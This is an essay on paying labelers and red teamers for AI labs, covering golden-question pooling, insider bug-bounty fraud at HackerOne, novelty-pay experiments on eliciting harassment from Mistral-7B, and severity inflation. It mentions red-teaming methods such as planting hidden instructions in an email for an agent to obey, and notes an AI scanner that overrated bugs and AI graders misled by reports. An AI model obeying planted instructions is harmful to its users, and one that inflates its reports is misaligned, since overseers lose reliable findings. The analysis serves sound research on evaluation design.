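Unlike separate people in a group, one person with many accounts cares only about the accounts' total pay. The payments therefore have to make the combined reports accurate, although any one report may be false. In most of the simulated problems, one honest outsider was enough to make this possible, but it cost more than paying a same-sized group of separate people.

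These results apply only partly to labeling. They assume that each account has its own experience to report, as if someone with five accounts had hired the plumber five times. A labeler with five accounts probably reads the two letters once and submits the same opinion five times, so the lab pays five times for one label, even if that label is honest. The results also assume that the lab knows in advance how common good and bad plumbers are, and that forming an opinion takes no effort. Identity checks are probably a better defence against duplicate accounts than a cleverer payment rule.

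### Pooled golden questions

A lab that uses golden questions usually has a small set and shows each one many times, so labelers who compare what they have seen can look for repeats. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) introduces a browser plug-in that does this automatically. It sends a fingerprint of each question to a shared server, which counts the repeats and estimates how likely each question is to be golden. The labelers don't have to share their answers or even know each other.

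Suppose a job has 100 golden questions and 2,000 ordinary ones, and each ordinary question goes to three workers. If every worker starts with a quiz of ten golden questions, each golden question will have appeared five times on average after the first 50 workers, while no ordinary question appears more than three times.

The researchers simulated the plug-in on the records of two real jobs in which people classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that everyone used it and spent time only on the questions it flagged.

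| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 336 | 230 |
| Judgments | 29,594 | 76,183 |
| Golden share of the questions | 12.4%, or 4.4% after removing some | 4.3% |
| Time needed with the plug-in | As little as a fifth | About half |
| Accuracy on golden questions | Above the 70% pass mark | 4% lower, but above the 70% pass mark |

The time savings depend on how many workers take part. If only a tenth pool their questions, the server learns so slowly that they save almost no time before the job ends.

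People may also use such a tool differently from the simulated workers. Checco and colleagues asked 244 people to decide whether customer reviews mentioned a problem with size or fit. When the plug-in flagged every golden question correctly, people spent longer on the flagged questions but about the same time overall. Their average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, and their accuracy on the unflagged questions didn't fall. The researchers suggest that knowing where the checks were may have reduced stress. When the plug-in missed a third of the golden questions and was unsure about another third, the results were no different from those without it.

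This is weak evidence that pooling is harmless. The people who set the task also supplied the plug-in, so participants knew somebody was watching how they used it. Workers who install such a tool on their own are probably more interested in saving time than these participants were. The experiment also didn't test how many workers would install it.

A lab can counter collusion with a larger set of golden questions, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-used golden question next made no significant difference. A lab can look for people who rush the ordinary questions, but colluders can hide this by working on several tasks at once, and the check would also flag honest people who work fast. Turning all the text into images would make questions harder to fingerprint but would require rebuilding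 much of the platform. Keeping the same workers for longer also helps, because the lab gives fewer entry quizzes and so repeats its golden questions less.

Preference projects may be more vulnerable to collusion than these jobs. If most pairs go to only one labeler, a pair that two friends have both seen is probably a check. A cheap defence is to also send some ordinary pairs to many labelers as decoys.

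Labelers can't recognise the checks if the lab chooses which items to check after the labels arrive. These checks take an expert's time, but a few can also expose pooling. If a labeler gets 95% of the golden questions right but does much worse on equally clear items that an expert checks later, the labeler is probably recognising the golden questions.

### When red teamers share their methods

Cooperation between red teamers can be good for a lab. One person may know how to get a hidden instruction into an email, and another how to make an agent obey it. Neither has anything to report alone. A lab that accepts joint reports and splits the reward learns about a flaw it would otherwise have missed.

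The lab gains nothing when friends only share a finished attack, and the payment rule determines who loses. If a bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, sharing only changes who gets the money. If it pays everyone who submits the flaw, the lab can end up paying ten friends for one discovery. In a contest with a fixed pool, the other entrants lose money. Suppose 3,000 successful attacks share $15,000, so each attack earns $5, and ten friends made ten attacks each. If each friend submits all 100, their combined winnings rise from $500 to about $3,850, and everyone else's fall by the same amount.

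Sharing can also help criminals. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026), a theoretical study in *Management Science*, models a company and outside hackers who race to find the same flaw. A bounty brings in some hackers who wouldn't otherwise have looked, and persuades others to report the flaw instead of exploiting it. A third group can earn so much from an attack that the bounty doesn't tempt them. The model covers cooperation and competition between the company and the hackers, not among the hackers.

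Shared tools make all three groups better at finding flaws. Zhou and Hui conclude that a company should encourage sharing only if it needs the hackers' skill or can keep the information among people it has verified. A lab could therefore let vetted red teamers exchange methods in a private programme, while asking participants in a public one not to share theirs until the lab has fixed the flaw.

They also find that penalties for duplicate and invalid reports can backfire. Hackers then spend more time checking their reports and less time searching for bugs, which hurts a company that depends on them and could have processed the extra reports cheaply. Better software for recognising duplicates doesn't have this drawback. For a lab worried about friends who submit the same attack, grouping similar reports and paying once per group is probably safer than fining people for overlap.

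### Sharing prizes and sabotaging rivals

Two people who compete for a $10,000 prize under Tullock's formula each spend $2,500 on effort and expect a profit of $2,500. If they secretly agree to split the prize whoever wins, neither has a reason to try, so each makes $5,000 and the organiser pays the full prize for almost no work.

Such deals are much harder to make in a large contest. If seven of ten equal entrants act as a single team against the other three, they expect a total profit of $625, compared with $700 if they competed separately. Their restraint mostly benefits the three outsiders. A team of eight does gain, with $1,111 instead of $800, but a new entrant could then take some of that profit. Open entry is therefore a good defence against prize-sharing. A private contest with three or four invited experts is vulnerable, and an open contest might be too if only a few entrants can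 break the hardest model.

Ranking people also gives them a reason to harm each other. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the winner depends only on the gap between the two results, so making a rival's work worth $1 less helps as much as making your own worth $1 more. A labeler on a rank bonus might give colleagues bad advice in the team chat, and a red teamer might leak a rival's best attack for others to copy. Red teamers who attack a model separately have less opportunity for sabotage than those who work as a team. These are predictions from economic models, and testing them would require private messages or records of where the prize money went after a real contest.

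### Insiders

Bug bounties are open to another kind of collusion, because someone inside the company can leak or plant a flaw for an accomplice to report. An outsider might get $25,000 for a jailbreak that an employee would get no extra pay for finding at work.

The best-documented insider case is from HackerOne. In 2022 the company found that an employee had copied other people's reports and sent them to customers outside the platform under the name "rzlr". According to TechTarget, the employee was responsible for triage and contacted seven customers. Vice reports that some of them paid. HackerOne found no sign that the copies had reduced the original reporters' rewards. The published accounts describe one person acting alone.

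Researchers often find the same flaw independently, so a duplicate report isn't suspicious in itself. SecureWorld (2022) reports that one HackerOne customer doubted that the overlap was a coincidence and explained why in detail. HackerOne then checked its access logs and found that only one employee had opened every report the customer had questioned. It locked the employee's laptop within 24 hours. According to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*, the company planned better logging, closer screening of new staff and stricter separation of data.

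The problem may have been older. Cimpanu (2022) recalls in *HackerOne discloses malicious insider incident, and nobody's surprised* that three years earlier a Romanian researcher had accused HackerOne employees of reusing his reports, though this was only an accusation.

Insiders with less to lose are more tempted to collude. Suppose an employee and an accomplice split a $25,000 bounty evenly. If getting caught would cost the employee $200,000 in future earnings, a 6% chance of detection makes the deal unattractive. For a temporary contractor who would lose $10,000, the chance has to be about 56%. A lab that gives triage to short-term contractors should therefore restrict what they can read and log their access.

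The lab should also record its own findings with a date as soon as staff make them. An outside report of the same flaw then counts as a duplicate and earns nothing, so there is no profit in leaking it. Employees can still keep a discovery out of the records, and honest outsiders have to trust the lab when it says it already knew about a flaw.

### Who has to collude under each scheme

Hourly pay gives labelers no reason to coordinate their answers, but they can still collude over the hours they report. A supervisor might approve time that nobody worked and take a share of the money, or someone who passed the screening might let others use their account.

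| Scheme | Who has to take part | What they gain | What the lab could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | A labeler and a supervisor, or people who share an account | Pay for idle hours or unscreened work | Overlapping log-ins, sudden changes in quality |
| Hidden checks | A large share of the labelers, or one person with the list of answers | The bonus, with little work on ordinary items | Much better results on golden questions than on later expert checks |
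| Peer prediction | A large group with a private rule, or anyone who uses the same AI | Up to 0.50 per task instead of 0.18 | Shared mistakes, especially on planted errors |
| Contests | Nearly all entrants to share a prize, or a few friends to share attacks | The prize for less effort, or credit for copies | Near-identical attacks from different accounts |
| Bug bounties | An insider, with or without an accomplice | Rewards for flaws that the company already knows about | Reports that match internal findings, unusual access to files |

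The HackerOne case is field evidence for the last row. The evidence on labelers comes from proofs, simulations and an experiment with a plug-in that the researchers supplied. None of these measured how often people collude on a live AI project. A data company could find out by giving one group of labelers golden questions that nobody else has seen, and a second group equally difficult questions that the company has used for months. If the second group passes more often, people are probably sharing the questions.

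## What happens when people work to the score?

A red teamer working alone can earn money without helping the lab. Suppose a lab pays $100 for each successful attack, and a red teamer spends five hours finding one. Rewording that attack takes ten minutes and each new version works, so an hour of rewording earns $600, while an hour spent looking for a different attack earns $20. By the end of a long day, the lab has paid the red teamer $2,000 for 20 reports of the same failure.

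A labeler can do something similar without breaking any rule. Suppose a lab pays 10 cents each time a labeler picks the same answer as a reviewer, who prefers the longer answer on 75% of pairs. A labeler who reads both answers and reports an honest opinion matches the reviewer 70% of the time. One who always picks the longer answer matches 75% of the time and only has to glance at the pair. The lab sees agreement rise and may think its labels are improving, but a reward model trained on those labels will learn little except that people like long answers.

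Three economists tried to fix the score used for red teamers by adding what it left out, but this made the results worse.

### Paying red teamers for novelty

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) proposed paying red teamers for how new an attack is as well as how harmful, so that each person has a reason to look where nobody else has. The three describe two tests of the idea in a draft paper, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025). Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), gives a fuller account.

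The researchers recruited 521 people on Prolific in April 2025 and another 554 in July. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model, and tried to make it write harassing text. An automatic classifier from OpenAI scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. People in the control group saw this score and earned a bonus in proportion to their highest score in each chat. People in the other group saw both the harassment score and a novelty score, and were paid for the highest product of the two.

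The novelty score came from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in this case, that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. You can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The novelty of a reply with embedding u is then roughly

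1 − max cos(u, vⱼ),

where the vⱼ are the embeddings of all earlier replies that anyone in the same group had obtained, leaving out the current chat. A reply whose arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour scores 0.5, and one at 10 degrees scores about 0.015. A very harassing reply (0.8) that closely resembles an earlier one (0.1) earns 0.08 of the full bonus, while a milder but fresher one (0.4 on both) earns 0.16.

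Multiplying by a number below 1 also cuts people's pay, which could make them try less hard. So the researchers scaled novelty from 0 to 1 in the first experiment and from 1 to 2 in the second. For the same harassment, the novelty group earned no more than the control group in the first experiment and no less in the second.

| Average for the best reply in each chat | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty pay | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty pay |
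|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty, on a 0–1 scale | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The people paid for the combined score scored about a fifth lower on it in each experiment. They were much less successful at eliciting harassment, and the replies they got were hardly any more novel.

The draft gives p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 for the drop. These are the chances of a gap at least this large in the control group's favour if novelty pay had no effect. But the researchers had predicted the opposite, so a fairer test counts gaps in either direction, and Walter reports p-values of 0.050 and 0.074 for that test. Neither experiment is very strong evidence alone, but together they are stronger, because two gaps this large in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

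Novelty pay made people's own messages slightly more varied. The average distance of a message from the centre of its group's messages rose by 0.3% in the first experiment and 0.2% in the second.

### Why the bonus backfired

Walter's explanation for the result is that people couldn't pursue two goals at once. Lower effort doesn't explain it. The novelty group did send fewer messages per chat in the first experiment (8.5 compared with 9.3), but in the second, where it could earn more, the two groups sent almost the same number and the combined score still fell. Even when both groups used the same kind of attack, the novelty group usually got less harassment.

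The novelty score also gave people little help. They could see from it that a reply resembled an earlier one, but not which subjects or methods were still untried.

I think the measure has a worse problem for a lab that wants to find different weaknesses. Novelty scores were nearly the same for every kind of attack, so they seem to have reflected what the reply was about rather than how the person obtained it. A red teamer could get full credit for novelty by reusing one attack on a new subject, but would get almost none for finding a new way past the safeguards if the model produced a familiar insult.

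Pay for the same work also falls as the pool of earlier replies grows, because a new reply is more likely to resemble one of them closely. Software that searches for attacks has a similar problem. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *DiveR-CT* that rewarding distance from past attacks makes the search stagnate as the history grows.

The draft's one favorable result was that novelty pay bought more combined score per euro of bonus in the first experiment, but not in the second. In the later version, Walter calls this an artifact of the pay formula, and the averages in the table show why. In the first experiment, the novelty group's bonus was its combined score, so each unit of bonus bought exactly one unit of score. The control group earned at least 0.222 units of bonus for a score of 0.092, or about 0.41 per unit. In the second experiment, the novelty group earned roughly 0.187 + 0.079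 = 0.266 units for a score of 0.079, or about 0.30 per unit, while the control group's figure was about 0.40. The saving in the first experiment came from paying people less, and the lab could probably have saved much of the same money by cutting the ordinary bonus.

### A minimum level of harm

The researchers' main remedy is a quality floor, which counts novelty only if a reply is harmful enough. To support it, they look only at replies above various harassment scores. Among replies that scored at least 0.5, average novelty was 0.42 under novelty pay in both experiments, compared with 0.41 and 0.40 in the control groups. The novelty group's combined score was also higher at most cut-offs in the first experiment, but only at the highest cut-off, 0.75, in the second.

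This is weaker support than it looks. If one group gets ten harassing replies and the other gets only the five best of those, the second group has the higher average, but the lab has fewer to work with. Nobody in either experiment was paid under a floor, so the comparison can't show how people would respond to one. A floor would also change little for novel but harmless replies, because multiplying the scores already paid almost nothing for them. A reply that scored 0.05 for harassment and 0.9 for novelty earned 4.5% of the bonus, which a floor would reduce to zero.

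Walter's other suggestion, to pursue the two goals one at a time, seems more likely to work. People would first explore widely to find promising areas, then concentrate on getting harmful replies in those areas. This would directly address the problem of divided attention, but it is also untested.

The experiments are limited to one type of harm and one old model, which the researchers chose because its loose safeguards made it fairly easy to break. A classifier did all the scoring, and its scores may not reflect what matters to a lab. The participants were ordinary Prolific users, and professionals might cope better with two goals. The draft is also unfinished and twice gives the number of participants as "over 200", while the dissertation gives 1,075, the sum of the two groups.

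Paying for originality can work when the task is easier. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a sales pitch for a camera. Half could use a chatbot. Some could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and others for meeting a quality standard.

Among the chatbot users, those with the originality bonus wrote more varied pitches and copied less of the chatbot's text. The stories showed the same tendency, but the difference could have been chance. Quality was somewhat lower, and the chatbot users' work was still less varied than that of people who wrote alone.

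Anyone can write a camera pitch that differs from the others, but most of Walter's participants had trouble getting even one harassing reply. A lab might therefore benefit from paying for originality when it hires people to write prompts, especially if it worries that they all ask the same chatbot for help. It would still have to choose one of many embedding models to measure originality, and Jo and Raghavan point out that the differences such models measure are hard to interpret.

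### Inflated severity and split reports

Bug bounties usually pay by severity, so reporters have a reason to make a flaw sound worse than it is. *Removing Bug Hunter-set Severity* (2025) explains why Bugbop, a small bounty company, stopped letting hunters rate their own findings. Everyone who ran a customer's programme had told Bugbop to be skeptical of those ratings. Bugbop now lets an AI system set the severity, and it sells that system, so it isn't a neutral source.

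An AI grader may believe whatever the reporter writes. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) studies how the narrative in a report leads language models to misjudge severity. Even ratings that people negotiate can reflect the reporter's account. In one case, a flaw scored 8.1 out of 10 ("high") on a bounty platform and 3.5 ("low") in the US government's vulnerability database. A low score often depends on facts outside the report, such as whether an attacker on the internet can reach the faulty code. The reporter may not know those facts and has no reason to look for them.

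Exaggeration doesn't always come from greed, since Anthropic's free scanning service also overrated the bugs it reported to curl.

Grading errors also weaken the reason to look for serious flaws, as *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) observes. Under curl's old rewards, a low-severity flaw earned $500 and a critical one $10,000. If the programme confused the two 20% of the time, a critical flaw would earn $8,100 on average and a low-severity one $2,400, shrinking the gap from $9,500 to $5,700. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* suggests higher rewards or clearer criteria. Clearer criteria seem better here, since higher rewards would also make exaggeration more profitable.

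Reporters can also split one flaw into several reports. If the same coding mistake affects 12 pages of a website and each report pays $500, someone who sends 12 reports makes $6,000 instead of $500. HackerOne advises programmes to treat the later reports as duplicates or pay much less for them. It tells programmes to consider, among other things, whether a single change would fix everything. As an exception, someone who maps all or many of the affected places can get one discretionary bonus. Without that exception, a reporter who has found the mistake on one page would have no reason to mention the other 11.

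This is harder to apply to a language model, because there may be no single faulty line to change. A lab could instead block the first attack and then retry the other 19. Those that no longer work were probably variants of it. But a better fix will also stop more attacks that aren't variants, so the red teamer will earn less.

### Findings held back for a better price

For several years Google held Pwnium, a one-day contest at a security conference for attacks on its Chrome software. In 2015 it replaced the contest with a year-round offer, with a top reward of $50,000. One reason, according to Willis (2015) in *Pwnium V*, was that anyone who found a good enough attack earlier in the year would very likely keep it until the contest, leaving users exposed in the meantime. Willis gives no count of the flaws that people actually held back.

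The temptation depends on how likely someone else is to report the flaw first. Suppose a flaw pays $10,000 today and $50,000 at a contest in six months, and each month there is a chance h that a rival reports it. Waiting pays better on average if

(1 − h)⁶ × $50,000 > $10,000,

which is true whenever h is below about 24%. A rival would have to be quite close behind before it made sense to report at once. AI tools that lead many people to the same flaws raise h, so they should make hoarding less attractive. A lab that runs both a bounty and occasional contests can also narrow the gap between what they pay, or accept earlier bounty reports as contest entries.

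### Speed targets and the checker's taste

A speed target draws effort away from judgment, and it can also make the lab's time records inaccurate when people switch off the timer to look faster, as Josh Dzieza's television writer did. If a task takes an hour and people log 45 minutes, the company may reasonably conclude that 45 minutes is enough and make that the limit on the next project. Honest workers then look slow, and the company loses the information it needs to notice that its limits are too tight.

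Labelers who work to a reviewer's taste make a different record unreliable. In the opening example, the reviewer chose the shorter answer on a quarter of the pairs, presumably because the longer one was flawed. A reward model could learn the most from those pairs, but the labeler who always picks the longer answer gets all of them wrong. This makes the labels less useful even on a project where labelers are supposed to copy the reviewer's judgment.

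Guessing what others think isn't always harmful. Shaw and colleagues got better work from people whose pay depended on predicting other workers' answers, perhaps because reading carefully was the best way to predict them. Guessing does harm when the checker has a habit that a labeler can copy without reading.

Who judges the work can change how people do it. In experiments with idea contests, *The Creativity Contest* found that people shared more ideas when peers judged them than when managers did, but the ideas were less useful and less creative. Splitting the same prize money among more winners also brought in more ideas, but they were less novel. Neither result comes from labeling, but a lab that replaces its expert reviewers with other labelers or an AI grader should expect people to change how they work.

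One drawback of an AI grader is that it is easier to practice for than a human reviewer, whose habits take longer to learn. Someone paid to write example answers can have a similar chatbot rate several drafts, then submit the one it rates highest.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to pay for coverage, the range of different weaknesses the lab knows about. Each red teamer would earn the value of the coverage that would be lost without their reports. The 19 rewordings in the opening example would earn nothing. But if two people independently find the same $1,000 flaw, removing either report leaves coverage unchanged, so a strict version of the rule pays both nothing. Paying the full amount to whoever reported first makes the second person's income depend on timing, and splitting it gives people a reason to submit a friend's attack.

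The lab also has to define coverage. It can list harms and methods and pay for each new combination, but the list will leave out weaknesses nobody has thought of. The lab can instead measure coverage with embeddings, which doesn't require a list, but Walter's results show that this measure can fit badly with what a lab wants.

A lab can instead keep its measure secret or change it often. Suppose it will pay a $60 bonus for passing a test of either speed or accuracy, and passing each test takes $20 worth of effort. If the lab announces that speed counts, people work only on speed. If they know it will pick one of the two at random after the work is done, passing each test is worth $30 on average, so they work on both. This works only if the bonus is above $40, because below that a half chance of winning it is worth less than the $20 of effort.

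Keeping secret which of two measures will set the bonus helps much less if the bonus rises steadily with each measure. Choosing between them at random then pays the same on average as giving each half the weight, so a labeler who doesn't mind risk will still put all their effort into whatever raises the score fastest. Rotating reviewers is a gentler way to vary the measure, and it makes learning one person's taste less profitable. A labeler who agrees much more with the usual reviewer than with a new one has probably been copying the usual reviewer's taste.

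If the measure is hidden, workers can't tell what the lab wants or why their pay has changed. Few data workers find the standards for keeping their job completely clear as it is, and hiding the measure would make that worse. It would also keep the measure from people who would gladly have done the right thing.

Later audits give the lab time to look properly. It holds back part of the pay, H, and releases it unless an expert check goes badly. Suppose that going by length saves a labeler $40 worth of effort a week, and that an audit catches 80% of those who do it but also fails 5% of careful labelers. If the lab audits a share a of the weeks, careful work pays better when

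a × (0.80 − 0.05) × H > $40.

If the lab audits one week in ten, H has to be about $533, more than the $435 a typical respondent to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned in a week. If it audits half the weeks, H only has to be about $107, but the lab pays for five times as many audits. Either way, mistaken failures cost a careful labeler an average of $2.70 a week. With the rarer audits, that loss comes as an occasional $533, which someone with rent to pay may not be able to afford.

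Delaying pay also gives the company a chance to keep money it owes, the danger Shapiro and Stiglitz saw in any promise of later pay. An outside organisation could hold the money and run the audits. In 2024, Rehse and colleagues proposed a similar separation for red teaming, with independent validators who judge whether an output is harmful and how severe the harm is.

Finally, a lab can let experienced people decide what a piece of work deserves. A good judge will see that 20 attacks are really one, or that a frightening report describes a trivial bug, even if no rule anticipates either trick. But the lab has to pay someone to judge every report, and red teamers have to trust those judgments. HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* explains that a programme can still close a report as a duplicate after triage, for example because it already knew of the flaw. HackerOne has a mediation team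 for disputes. Google reserved an even broader right when it replaced Pwnium, calling the new rewards discretionary and open to change at any time.

A lab can reduce this risk while still using the judge. Suppose a red teamer spends 20 hours on a report and has a 60% chance of a $3,000 reward. That averages $90 an hour, but there is a 40% chance of earning nothing. If the lab instead pays $60 an hour and lets the judge award a $1,000 bonus with the same 60% chance, the average is still $90 an hour, and the red teamer earns at least $1,200. The smaller bonus also leaves less to gain from impressing the judge.
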